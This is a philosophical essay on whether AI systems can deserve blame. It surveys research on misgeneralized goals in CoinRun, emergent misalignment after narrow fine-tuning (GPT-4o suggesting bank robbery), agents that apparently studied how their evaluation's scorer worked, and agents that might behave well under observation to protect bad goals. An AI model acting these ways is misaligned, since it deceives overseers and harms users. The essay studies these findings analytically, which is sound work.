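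Ease of reprogramming causes a similar problem. Altehenger and colleagues cite the flexibility of Tesber's design as a reason to think it could easily have had better desires. This suggests that a taxi that accepts new goals overnight is easier to blame than one whose makers etched its goal permanently into a chip, unless they could just as easily have etched a different one.

Altehenger and colleagues don't claim that blame increases as the better world gets nearer. They could treat nearness as a threshold. Once there was a serious possibility that Tesber would care, the degree of blame would depend only on how little it does care. On this reading, a machine is not more blameworthy just because it is easier to reprogram. But an agent whose indifference is fixed firmly enough would still escape blame, and this could include some people. Suppose that a psychopath's genes make him as unlikely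 as a dog to care about strangers, and that he kills one of them for money. The condition would excuse him, although Altehenger and colleagues cite several theorists who hold psychopaths blameworthy in the attributability sense. (If he killed because he wanted his victim to suffer, he would be acting from ill will and would not escape.)

Another way to pick out the relevant absence is to ask what was supposed to happen. When a houseplant dies, people attribute its death to the owner's failure to water it, not the neighbour's, though either could easily have watered it. In the same way, Tesber's lack of concern explains the death because anything that drives on a public road ought to give weight to human life. This treats the two firms' taxis alike. But a car ought to have working brakes too, and nobody blames a car for lacking them. Getting from this sort of "ought" to blame requires assuming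 that people can make moral demands on a taxi, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

### Dogs and small children

The condition about nearby worlds also has to exempt dogs and toddlers from blame. They have desires but often don't want what is morally right, so the desire view might otherwise seem to make them blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues argue that biology prevents dogs and toddlers from having a desire as sophisticated as an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people. No nearby world contains a toddler with that desire, so its absence cannot explain what a toddler does.

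But toddlers rarely kill anyone, and a simple desire not to hurt his sister would have stopped a two-year-old from biting her. Small children seem to have some desires of this kind. In experiments that Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published in 2006, nearly all of the 18-month-olds helped an adult at least once without reward, for example by handing back something he had dropped. If a toddler can want to help a stranger, he could plausibly have wanted not to hurt his sister.

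The case of dogs is less clear, because a dog that doesn't bite may only want to avoid a scolding. But if genetic engineers learned to produce dogs that cared about strangers, and the procedure became as easy as a software update, an untreated dog that could easily have had it would have been only a small change away from caring. It would then be blameworthy if it bit someone, which can't be right. One could reply that a dog with different genes would be a different dog, but then a taxi with a new goal and new training might also be a different taxi, and Tesber itself could not easily have been better.

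Altehenger and colleagues' second, more secure reply is that even if toddlers and dogs are blameworthy, they are blameworthy only in the attributability sense. People can call a two-year-old selfish and disapprove of his biting without thinking that he deserves to suffer for it. Talbert and Angela Smith cannot give this reply, because they hold that an agent who is responsible in this sense is responsible in every sense that matters. Anyone who does give it has to accept that the blame Tesber deserves may be no more serious than the blame people direct at toddlers.

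### A machine that has stopped learning

According to the reward theory, desire depends on learning, but many AI systems learn only during training. Before release, their makers freeze the numerical settings that training produced.

Suppose the taxi company changes Tesber on a Monday night so that a profit no longer produces a learning signal. On Tuesday, Tesber drives just as it did before and runs over the man for the same apparent reason. If the reward theory is right, Tesber had an intrinsic desire for profit on Monday and has none on Tuesday. Without any desires, it could not be blameworthy for the killing.

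A defender might say that the desire is still there as long as the learning software is installed, even if it is switched off, just as a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile. But the company could delete the software, and Tesber would still drive the same way. Arpaly and Schroeder could then say that Tesber is acting from habit. That may fairly describe a simple machine that repeats what worked before, but it is less convincing for Tesber, which calculates on the spot that running over this man is the fastest way to make money.

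Altehenger and colleagues can avoid this result because they don't rely on the reward theory alone. If desires are dispositions to act, Tesber still wants profit on Tuesday, because it still does whatever it represents as profitable. The theory that defines desires by their functions also allows this, since training gave Tesber's settings the function of producing profit. But Altehenger and colleagues would then have to give up the reward theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder themselves combine with the principle about blame, and rely on another theory for machines of this kind.

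### Commitment as a condition of blame

Other recent writers think a machine needs some grasp of moral norms before anyone can hold it responsible. *Can AI systems have free will?*, for instance, takes the view that free will is not enough for responsibility.

In that paper (2026), an agent has free will if it acts intentionally, can choose between alternatives and controls the resulting actions. To be morally responsible, it must also be capable of moral thought. Tesber might have free will without being capable of moral thought.

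Of the two drivers, Travis presumably understands that killing is wrong, while Tesber may have no idea of right and wrong at all. On the desire view this difference doesn't matter, because moral ignorance is no excuse. But Ben, who believed what his elders taught him about insults, could at least think about whether they were right. A complete inability to think about morality is a more plausible excuse than ignorance like his.

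In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that a system's accountability depends on whether it has a strong enough commitment to the norm it has broken. Someone committed to a norm tends to comply with it, and also accepts criticism when she fails and tries to do better. He thinks researchers can test for commitments without first finding beliefs and desires inside the system. They can make a goal harder or easier to achieve and see whether the system changes its methods to keep doing as well as it can.

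He illustrates this with three vegans. One eats meat when a restaurant has nothing else, another holds out until she is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. All three are committed to veganism, and the strength of each commitment depends on how much difficulty it survives. He finds weak commitments in language models too. GPT-3 often agreed when a user told it that 3 + 3 is 7, while the later GPT-4 kept to the right answer.

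When a system breaks a norm it has no real commitment to, Fleig-Goldstein considers it incompetent, not accountable. On his view, people should repair a faulty thermostat rather than condemn it. He would presumably say the same of Tesber, which has no commitment to avoiding deaths. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber's lack of concern makes it blameworthy, whereas he would treat that lack of concern as a reason not to hold Tesber accountable.

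Fleig-Goldstein might even blame the taxi with the faulty sensor instead. If it slows down in fog and relies on radar when its camera is dirty, it has some commitment to not hitting people, so it may be competent enough to hold accountable. He thinks a failure is usually excusable if it comes from a limitation the agent could not reasonably have improved, and blameworthy if the agent could have improved it. If the taxi had ignored a week of warnings about its sensor, he could blame it for the death.

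Fleig-Goldstein is writing about accountability and Altehenger and colleagues about attributability, so their views don't directly contradict each other. Someone could consistently call Tesber ruthless and send it for repair. The disagreement is clearer with human beings. Fleig-Goldstein does not recognise a class of people who are competent but beyond reform. If nothing could bring Travis to care about other people's lives, he would count as incompetent, and the state might confine him to protect others but not because he deserved it. Someone could therefore escape blame by being bad enough, as with Strawson's man who has no moral sense.

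Fleig-Goldstein's view does handle dogs better. He thinks dogs have weak commitments, which they tend to break when the food is tempting enough or the owner has left the room. He cites research which found that dogs give a guilty look when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing. This is evidence against some owners' claim that the look shows a dog knows it has done wrong. Since he doesn't blame dogs because of how they behave when tempted or unwatched, the availability of cheap gene editing would not change whether an untreated dog is blameworthy.

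### What blaming a machine could achieve

Even if Tesber is blameworthy, blaming it might be pointless. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, treat this as a separate question and answer it by asking what blame does for people. They set aside retribution, partly because they doubt that it is ever good in itself for a guilty party to suffer. Blame is also unlikely to harm a machine. It probably can't cause a machine pain, and it can't frustrate Tesber's desire not to be blamed, because Tesber, unlike most people, has no such desire.

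Blame has other uses that don't depend on its effect on the target, and Altehenger and colleagues describe three. The dead man's sister can call the killing ruthless as a protest, to show that she does not accept what happened to him. A passenger who joins in signals that he holds to the norm Tesber broke and is prepared to defend it. Blame can also start a conversation among other people about what Tesber did and what taxis ought to value, even though Tesber can't take part.

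Blaming Tesber might be worthwhile even if Tesber were not blameworthy, just as a crowd might send a useful message by burning an effigy. Altehenger and colleagues reply that blame can be appropriate in two ways. It may be justified overall because the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against, or there may be nothing wrong with it at all. There is always something wrong with blaming something that isn't blameworthy, just as there is with being amused by a joke that isn't funny. So we cannot conclude from the benefits of blame that Tesber deserves it, and that conclusion still depends on the argument about missing desires.

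Some philosophers think that blame has one primary purpose. For Michael McKenna, it is to have a moral conversation with the person blamed, and for Miranda Fricker, it is to make that person feel sorry. If either is right, blaming Tesber doesn't serve blame's primary purpose. Altehenger and Menges conclude only that people have a reason to extend blame to AI systems, and other reasons could outweigh it. One such reason is that people could usually protest to the company instead. The company can answer, pay the family and change the taxis, so it will often be the better target.

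Altehenger and colleagues also limit their claim to attributability because this makes it easier to accept. The many people who find the idea of a blameworthy machine absurd may be thinking of punishing one. Altehenger and colleagues claim only that it is correct to call Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of what it did. Limiting the claim also helps to answer the objection that engineers gave the machine its character, since a person can be ruthless no matter how he became that way.

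Some research suggests that ordinary people would not find this limited claim so strange. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) cites a study by Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti in which people held AI systems morally responsible for wrongs such as racist parole decisions. It also cites a study in which people showed less moral concern for AI and robots than for apple trees and murderers. So people can hold a machine morally responsible while caring very little about what happens to it.

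### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't fully predict or control what the machines will do after learning, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible, but the machines can't be responsible either. Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and argued that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the aircraft itself could fairly be held responsible.

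Altehenger and colleagues argue that the machine can be responsible. How far this fills the gap depends on what sort of responsibility is missing. Sparrow wanted someone to punish, and others want someone who has to explain and justify what happened. Altehenger and colleagues don't claim that a machine can fill either role. Their account fills the gap only for people who want to know whether the act shows a fault in some agent's will. It wouldn't give a family the compensation or trial they wanted, and Altehenger and colleagues accept that society needs separate arrangements for deterrence and compensation.

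Tesber is also a poor example of the gap. Somebody built a taxi that valued only profit and put it on public roads, and anyone could have foreseen the danger. Altehenger and colleagues allow that the designers or users may be blameworthy as well. A better example would be a taxi whose makers carefully trained it to value human life, but which learned to disregard human life in a way nobody could have predicted.

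*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) addresses the gap by proposing that the person on whose behalf an AI agent acts should be able to state the agenda she gave it as a set of reasons. If the agent causes harm, others can then ask her to justify that agenda. She is answerable from the start, but she may be to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. This means someone can answer questions even when the machine can't, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone is to blame, since her reasons may have been good.

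*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) warns, as Véliz does, that blaming machines could let people escape blame, and argues that the public's wish to punish AI will depend on the capacities people think it has, not on those it really has. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites an experiment based on publicised AI failures. When the story described a moral violation, participants thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they did not think worse of the organisation, the programmers or the users. The paper's own study examines what happens to the machine's share of the fault when mock jurors can no longer assign any to it.

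That share of the blame may not go to whoever deserves it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls it a "moral crumple zone" when the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame for a machine's failure. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors brought criminal charges against the safety driver but not against Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. According to Ethics Unwrapped, she had been streaming a television show on her phone. She was clearly at fault if she was watching the show, but she had not designed the car, which made no allowance for people crossing the road where Herzberg did.

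## Whether AI systems fail through wrong goals or faulty thinking

Tesber is fictional, and the desire view gives a reason to blame real machines only if some of their failures come from competently pursuing a wrong goal. If they fail only because they misread situations, lose track of long tasks or answer at random, they are like the taxi with the faulty sensor.

### Whether a clever machine could have a bad goal

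Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't rely on a machine clever enough to be dangerous to also see what is worth doing. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could plan better than any human and care only about counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible.

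Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He does not claim that the paperclip machine would be fully rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom's thesis fits well with Hume's separation of reason from passion but does not depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs can move people to act without desire, a very intelligent machine might never form those beliefs, or might have stronger desires that override them. So a Kantian who thinks Cora irrational can still accept the thesis.

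In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. A machine that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay clever for long, and a machine that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not get anything done. Setting such goals aside, he argues that anyone who denies the rest of the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years and enormous resources trying to build one that did. They must also believe that the society could not pursue the goal effectively itself. Armstrong finds this incredible, given that human goals have ranged from those of saints to those of serial killers. His argument shows that clever agents with terrible goals are possible, but it gives little indication of which goals engineers are likely to produce. He describes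 its practical use as mainly a warning to them.

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) argues that a machine with a complicated goal would probably be drawn into ethics. If the goal were to make paperclips, for example, nobody could write down in advance everything that counts as one. The machine would have to work out for itself whether to include staples, or clips that could never hold paper because it had turned all the paper into clips. But it seems that an agent can correct a goal only by reference to some further goal, which would then be its real final goal. Petersen responds that people often find out what they really want by making their goals and beliefs cohere, and he thinks a machine could do the same.

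A coherent agent does not plot against its own future self. Because software can copy itself, split and merge, Petersen expects the machine to find no sharp line between its future self and another program that carries on its purposes. It would also find no sharp line between its own purposes and those of its designers, and it would realise that they wanted paperclips for holding paper. Even a maniac designer would have inherited purposes from other people. The machine would end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

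Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and he allows that the argument doesn't apply to a machine with a very simple goal. Even a machine with complicated goals could learn why people wanted something without coming to want it for their reasons. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. This Caligula could agree that nothing deep separates one person from another and carry on as before.

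Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but object to how people use it to argue for existential risk. The usual argument combines it with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, like a human being's but greater, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at reaching a given goal. Programs already play board games better than any human, but they are harmless because they consider nothing outside the game. A dangerous program would have to look beyond the game and notice that it could also win by bribing its opponent or killing everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would never question whether winning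 is so important.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that skill at reaching goals is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. But it would need a standard to judge whether another goal was better, and the standard it has is its present goal. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would nearly always keep the goal it has. It could understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments and still not care.

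Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on, but he doubts that there are. He also admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. For a machine that does have one, his reply seems right, and the machine resembles Cora, who knows what is wrong with killing the guest and prefers the house. Experiments are needed to find out whether any existing machine is like this.

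### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes an early example from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. They then tested it on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

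Heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the same reward in the training levels, so the training could not favour one over the other. The failure became much less common when the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of those levels.

The agent was not trying to get the coin. If it had wanted the coin and falsely believed that the coin was at the end, it should have stopped when it came across the coin on the way. Perhaps it had never learned to recognise a coin, since it had no need to, but an agent that cannot recognise coins can hardly be trying to get one.

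It is less certain that the agent had a goal at all. Armstrong suggests an informal test: an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The CoinRun agent passes because it reached the end of levels it had never seen, but a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would pass too. CoinRun shows that an agent can remain skilled when its skill is directed at the wrong target, which is the pattern the desire view depends on. However, this agent is so simple that few people would call it indifferent to anything.

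### Bad code and bad character

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it did so in 20 per cent of its answers to eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and in 6 per cent of its answers to 48 that they had registered in advance.

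Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same kind of code in examples where the user asks for it to teach a security course. The malicious answers largely disappeared. A model that had merely learned to program badly should have behaved the same way after training on either set of examples. The two sets differ in what they imply about the assistant. Someone who hides a security hole in a customer's program is probably careless or malicious, but there is nothing careless or malicious about showing one to a class.

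Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that code was not essential. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and each set of advice made it broadly malicious. After training on bad car advice, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers then split the model's internal activity into about two million features and looked for the ones that had grown stronger. One, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the malice.

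Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results with four models whose settings are public. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. So models may learn from stories how villains talk, and training on a narrow set of bad answers may then lead them to talk that way.

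This is hard to explain as faulty thinking, because a model that recommends robbing a bank isn't making a factual mistake about banks. But other results count against the idea that it has acquired a bad goal. An agent that wanted to cause harm would presumably take more than 6 per cent of its opportunities to do so, unless it had a reason to hold back. Wang and colleagues also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo the change, so whatever the model had acquired was shallow.

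The malicious character is not very consistent, either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model separately on six kinds of bad example. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in at least 96 per cent of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet when the version trained on security advice was asked 350 questions ten times each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 97 per cent of them. All the versions looked less harmful in a single run than over ten, so they were answering the same question harmfully in some runs and harmlessly in others.

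Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that this kind of training also damages a model's ability to play any character consistently. They had models from four families adopt 100 personas and answer a questionnaire about morality ten times as each one. After training on insecure code, a measure of how stable the repeated answers were fell by 75 per cent on average, although the models did no detectably worse on a test of general knowledge. However, the measure also fell by 60 per cent after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning itself.

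Nadaf's own experiments are another reason for caution, because they did not reproduce the contrast that made Betley and colleagues' result look like a change of character. In a smaller model, the versions trained on insecure code gave malicious answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5 to 8 per cent of the time. Nadaf did find traces of the contrast in the first step of training.

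The misaligned models seem to resemble actors who slip in and out of a villain's part. An actor who plays Iago doesn't want to ruin anybody, and he has aims of his own offstage. It is not clear what, if anything, corresponds to those aims in a language model. If nothing does, the part may be the closest thing the model has to a will. That will would be weak and unsteady, so on the desire view it would attract little blame.

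### Whether models' preferences hang together

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They briefly described 500 outcomes, presented them to language models in pairs, and asked which outcome the model preferred. They then tried to give every outcome a number so that a model usually chose the outcome with the higher one. This is impossible if its preferences are circular, for example if it prefers a holiday to a car, the car to a piano and the piano to the holiday. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, and in the largest fewer than 1 per cent of the sets tested were circular. The numbers also predicted the larger models' choices better. Nobody had meant to instil some of the values. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others.

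Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable values. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' answers to surveys about values change a good deal with the format of the question. They object in particular to making a model choose between two options, because a preference found in this way can fade once the model may say that it has none. A person made to choose between two strangers' lives might always name the first one mentioned, and we would be wrong to infer that she cares more about him. (Mazeika and colleagues did present each pair in both orders to allow for this.)

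Coherent answers are also weaker evidence of goals than coherent behavior. A model could pick up a consistent set of opinions from its training text and never act on them. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models were also more likely to choose the outcomes they valued when making open-ended decisions. This is some evidence that the values guide their choices, but those decisions were hypothetical too.

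### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a system fails because it has the wrong goal, its errors should mostly be in the same direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent a model's errors are by giving it the same task many times and dividing its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts.

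Suppose three pharmacy robots should each dispense 10 milligrams of a drug, and an inspector tests each robot four times. Each robot's total error is the average squared distance of its doses from 10 milligrams, which always equals its bias squared plus its variance.

| Robot | Doses (mg) | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
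| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| C | 10, 14, 14, 18 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 1/3 |

Robots A and B are equally inaccurate, but A always gives 4 milligrams too much, while B's doses are all wrong but average out to the correct amount. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, they apply the same idea to probabilities instead of doses.

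Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the inconsistent share of their errors became. Longer attempts at the same question were also more inconsistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, though the trend was unsteady. They conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal steadily.

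That conclusion may go too far. The tasks all had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training did not reward the wrong thing to any important extent, so their experiments were unlikely to find wrong goals of the CoinRun kind. They say that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. The models also date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

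Bias does not amount to a wrong goal either. Robot A may have a badly adjusted scale, in which case it is as innocent as Ada. A wrong goal can also produce variance. If a robot overdosed patients for profit only when no inspector was nearby, its doses would vary, and much of its error would count as variance. Inconsistent errors are good evidence against a simple, steady goal, but an agent can have a goal and pursue it clumsily or selectively.

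A more recent case looks less like an accident. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents involved in an incident that July seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. If that is right, the agents were pursuing something their makers did not intend, and with some competence. But that aim may have been a means to another. Someone who studies how an examiner marks may care about marks for their own sake, which is a fault of desire, or may only have misunderstood what the examination is for.

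### Telling the two apart

Behaviour often fits both readings because what an agent does depends on its beliefs and its desires together. Robot A would give the same doses whether its scale read low or it wanted to sell more of the drug. The problem is worse with a capable agent. Bostrom points out that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as surviving and preventing changes to their final goals. An agent with a bad goal might therefore behave well under observation to protect itself and its goal, and so could look the same as an agent with a good goal.

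The inspector can do better by changing one thing at a time, such as telling robot A the true weight of each dose. If its only fault was a bad scale, it will start giving 10 milligrams, but if its goal is to sell more, it will keep giving the same dose. This test separates Ada's kind of fault from Cora's, but separating Ben's from Cora's would take a moral argument. Moral arguments are a less informative test for language models, which may agree with whatever a user tells them.

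She could also separate two goals that normally go together, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. If the pharmacy stopped charging by weight, a robot that wanted profit would lose its reason for overdosing, while a robot with a bad scale would keep overdosing. She could also use Fleig-Goldstein's test of making the goal harder to reach, because a robot that overdosed only because of a bad scale would not look for another way to the same result. Repeating each test many times would show whether the result was a fluke.

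Asking the robot what it wants is easier, but its answer can be misleading. The models that Weckauff and colleagues trained on security and legal advice described themselves as aligned, yet they were among the most harmful of the six. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that the internal patterns connected with harmful behaviour were almost independent of those connected with self-description.

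This leaves the possibility of looking inside. If robot A's internal states registered 14 milligrams while it reported 10, a faulty scale could not be the explanation. Experiments that change internal states are better still, because they show what produces the behaviour. Nadaf removed a small set of internal patterns from a model throughout its fine-tuning, and its misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to none. When he added the same patterns to the original model, they rose to as much as 45.4 per cent. (Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so he may have blocked the lesson as a whole and not just its spread.)

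But a pattern that produces bad behaviour need not be a desire. Nadaf found his by having the model read identical text twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the same speaker was described as careful, and recording the difference. He may therefore have measured the model's representation of who is speaking, which is closer to a belief than to a desire. If a misaligned model gives malicious answers because it represents the assistant as a villain and continues the conversation accordingly, its fault might be a mistake about its role. Equally, for a system whose conduct follows from the character it represents itself as having, there may be no difference between taking itself to be a villain and having a villain's aims.

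## Whether it matters how an agent came by its desires

Engineers gave Tesber its goal on purpose, whereas the agent in CoinRun learned a goal that nobody intended. Neither machine chose its goal. People don't choose most of their desires either, and an illness or a medicine can change what an adult wants without much affecting what they understand.

### A tumour and a medicine

In 2000, a schoolteacher in Virginia began collecting pornography, much of it showing children and adolescents. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, he did not remember having abnormal sexual urges for most of his life. He made advances to his young stepdaughter, his wife called the police, and a court convicted him of child molestation. The day before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, where he propositioned nurses and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady. A scan showed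 an egg-sized tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region that helps regulate social behaviour. After surgeons removed it, his urges faded and he eventually went home to his family. *From Neuroscience to Law* recounts that about a year later his headache came back and he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and a second operation stopped the urges again. His neurologists, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, published the case in 2003.

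The man's behaviour followed the tumour twice, so the tumour very likely caused it. It is less clear what the tumour changed. Swerdlow said the man knew his conduct was wrong, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *Law & Neuroscience* (2015) points out that doctors associate disease in this part of the brain with poor impulse control, not defects in moral reasoning. But his understanding was incomplete, since he thought nothing was wrong with him.

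He told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else. This suggests that he had lost control, but it does not show that he could not have resisted. He hid his second collection, so the risk of discovery still influenced him somewhat. That might be enough to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test of reactivity, which is easy to pass. In hospital, however, he made advances to staff when he could hardly have expected to get away with it.

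Burns thought the tumour might have released urges he already had, in which case it removed a restraint rather than giving him a new desire. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases in which people behaved sexually towards children after brain damage or disease. Most had also become impulsive in other ways, and Joyal concludes that the damage usually produces a general loss of inhibition or a greater sexual appetite, not a new interest in children. Reports described the earlier sexual interests of only 26 patients. Five had been attracted to children before and 21 apparently had not, though people have strong reasons to hide such an attraction. The evidence is also uneven, because 24 of the cases come from one publication about patients who had the same kind of brain inflammation. An expert panel, in *Acquired Pedophilia*, says that nobody yet knows how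 the damage leads to the behaviour.

Other patients seem to lose their concern for people. The neurologist Mario Mendez describes four people with frontotemporal dementia who committed crimes. They understood what they were doing and what might follow, but were not concerned enough to stop. They are real-life counterparts of Rosen's Bonnie, who lost her concern for others to a virus that left her reasoning intact. If blame depends only on how much an agent cares, these patients seem as blameworthy as anyone else who cares so little, but many people would hesitate to blame them as much.

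The M'Naghten test would not have excused the schoolteacher, since he knew that he was doing wrong. A test of self-control might have excused him, but most jurisdictions have abandoned it, according to The Neuroethics Blog (2012). The blog quotes scholars who think it is unjust to excuse damaged understanding but not damaged control, because this treats some brain lesions as "morally superior to others". Their objection about fairness is persuasive, but a court would still need evidence that a particular defendant could not control himself, and a scan showing a tumour is not enough on its own.

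Medicines for Parkinson's disease provide evidence from many more people. Dopamine agonists imitate the effects of dopamine in the brain, and some patients who take them start to gamble compulsively. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They looked for impulse control disorders involving gambling, sexual behaviour, buying and eating. Penn Medicine reports that 17.1 per cent of those taking dopamine agonists had such a disorder, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Gambling affected 5 per cent of all the patients. An early conference report, which MDedge covered, gave lower figures of 3.5 per cent for those taking the drugs and 1.6 per cent for the rest.

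If the drugs caused the whole difference, they caused about six in ten of the disorders among the patients taking them (10.2 of the 17.1 percentage points). But the study examined each patient only once, so it could not show whether the drug or the disorder came first. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* describes an earlier study of 1,884 patients' records that gives better evidence of a causal link. In that study, gambling appeared when doctors increased the treatment and stopped when they reduced it.

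About five in six patients on the drugs had none of the four disorders. This doesn't mean the others could have resisted, because the same drug may affect people's brains differently. We also can't infer that they were helpless, because researchers identified the disorders with questionnaires about behaviour. These can show that a man gambles too much, but not whether he could have stopped.

A patient who cannot stop gambling may still be able to report the first signs or give his bank cards to his wife, if his doctor has warned him. If he knowingly does neither, he is to blame in the derivative sense for some of the losses, even if he could not resist once he was in the casino. The schoolteacher had no such warning the first time, but when the headaches and urges returned, he had reason to suspect the tumour, unless it had again impaired his ability to see that anything was wrong.

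### Values replaced overnight

Desire and self-control are hard to separate in these patients, so philosophers have imagined people who get new desires but keep all their abilities. Alfred Mele has used such examples since the 1990s, and his book *Manipulated Agents* (2019) discusses two characters called Chuck and Sally.

Chuck enjoys killing people and fully approves of enjoying it. When he was younger he tortured animals and sometimes felt guilty, but he wanted to be someone who did as he pleased, so he worked at hardening himself until the guilt went away. Sally is one of the kindest people alive. One night, while she sleeps, a team of brainwashers erases her values and gives her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and kills him.

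By the end of the day Chuck and Sally want the same things and reason equally well. If blame depended only on what an agent is like when she acts, they would be equally to blame, but most readers feel that Sally is not to blame. Mele explains the difference by their histories. The brainwashers bypassed Sally's capacity to assess and change her own values, and left her with values she could not get rid of in the time she had. Nobody did this to Chuck, who formed his own character.

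In *Psychiatric Disorder and the Reactive Attitudes*, Glover attributes to Aristotle the view that people are responsible for their characters because they formed them by their own free actions, as a man becomes self-indulgent by spending his time drinking. Chuck fits this view. It also helps to explain why we judge a new nun by her piety, although it may be a recent and dramatic change, but do not judge a man by the bad temper that came with his dementia. The nun chose the life that made her pious. A more ambitious argument starts from the fact that the dispositions that led someone to his first choices came from somewhere else.

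### Pereboom's four cases

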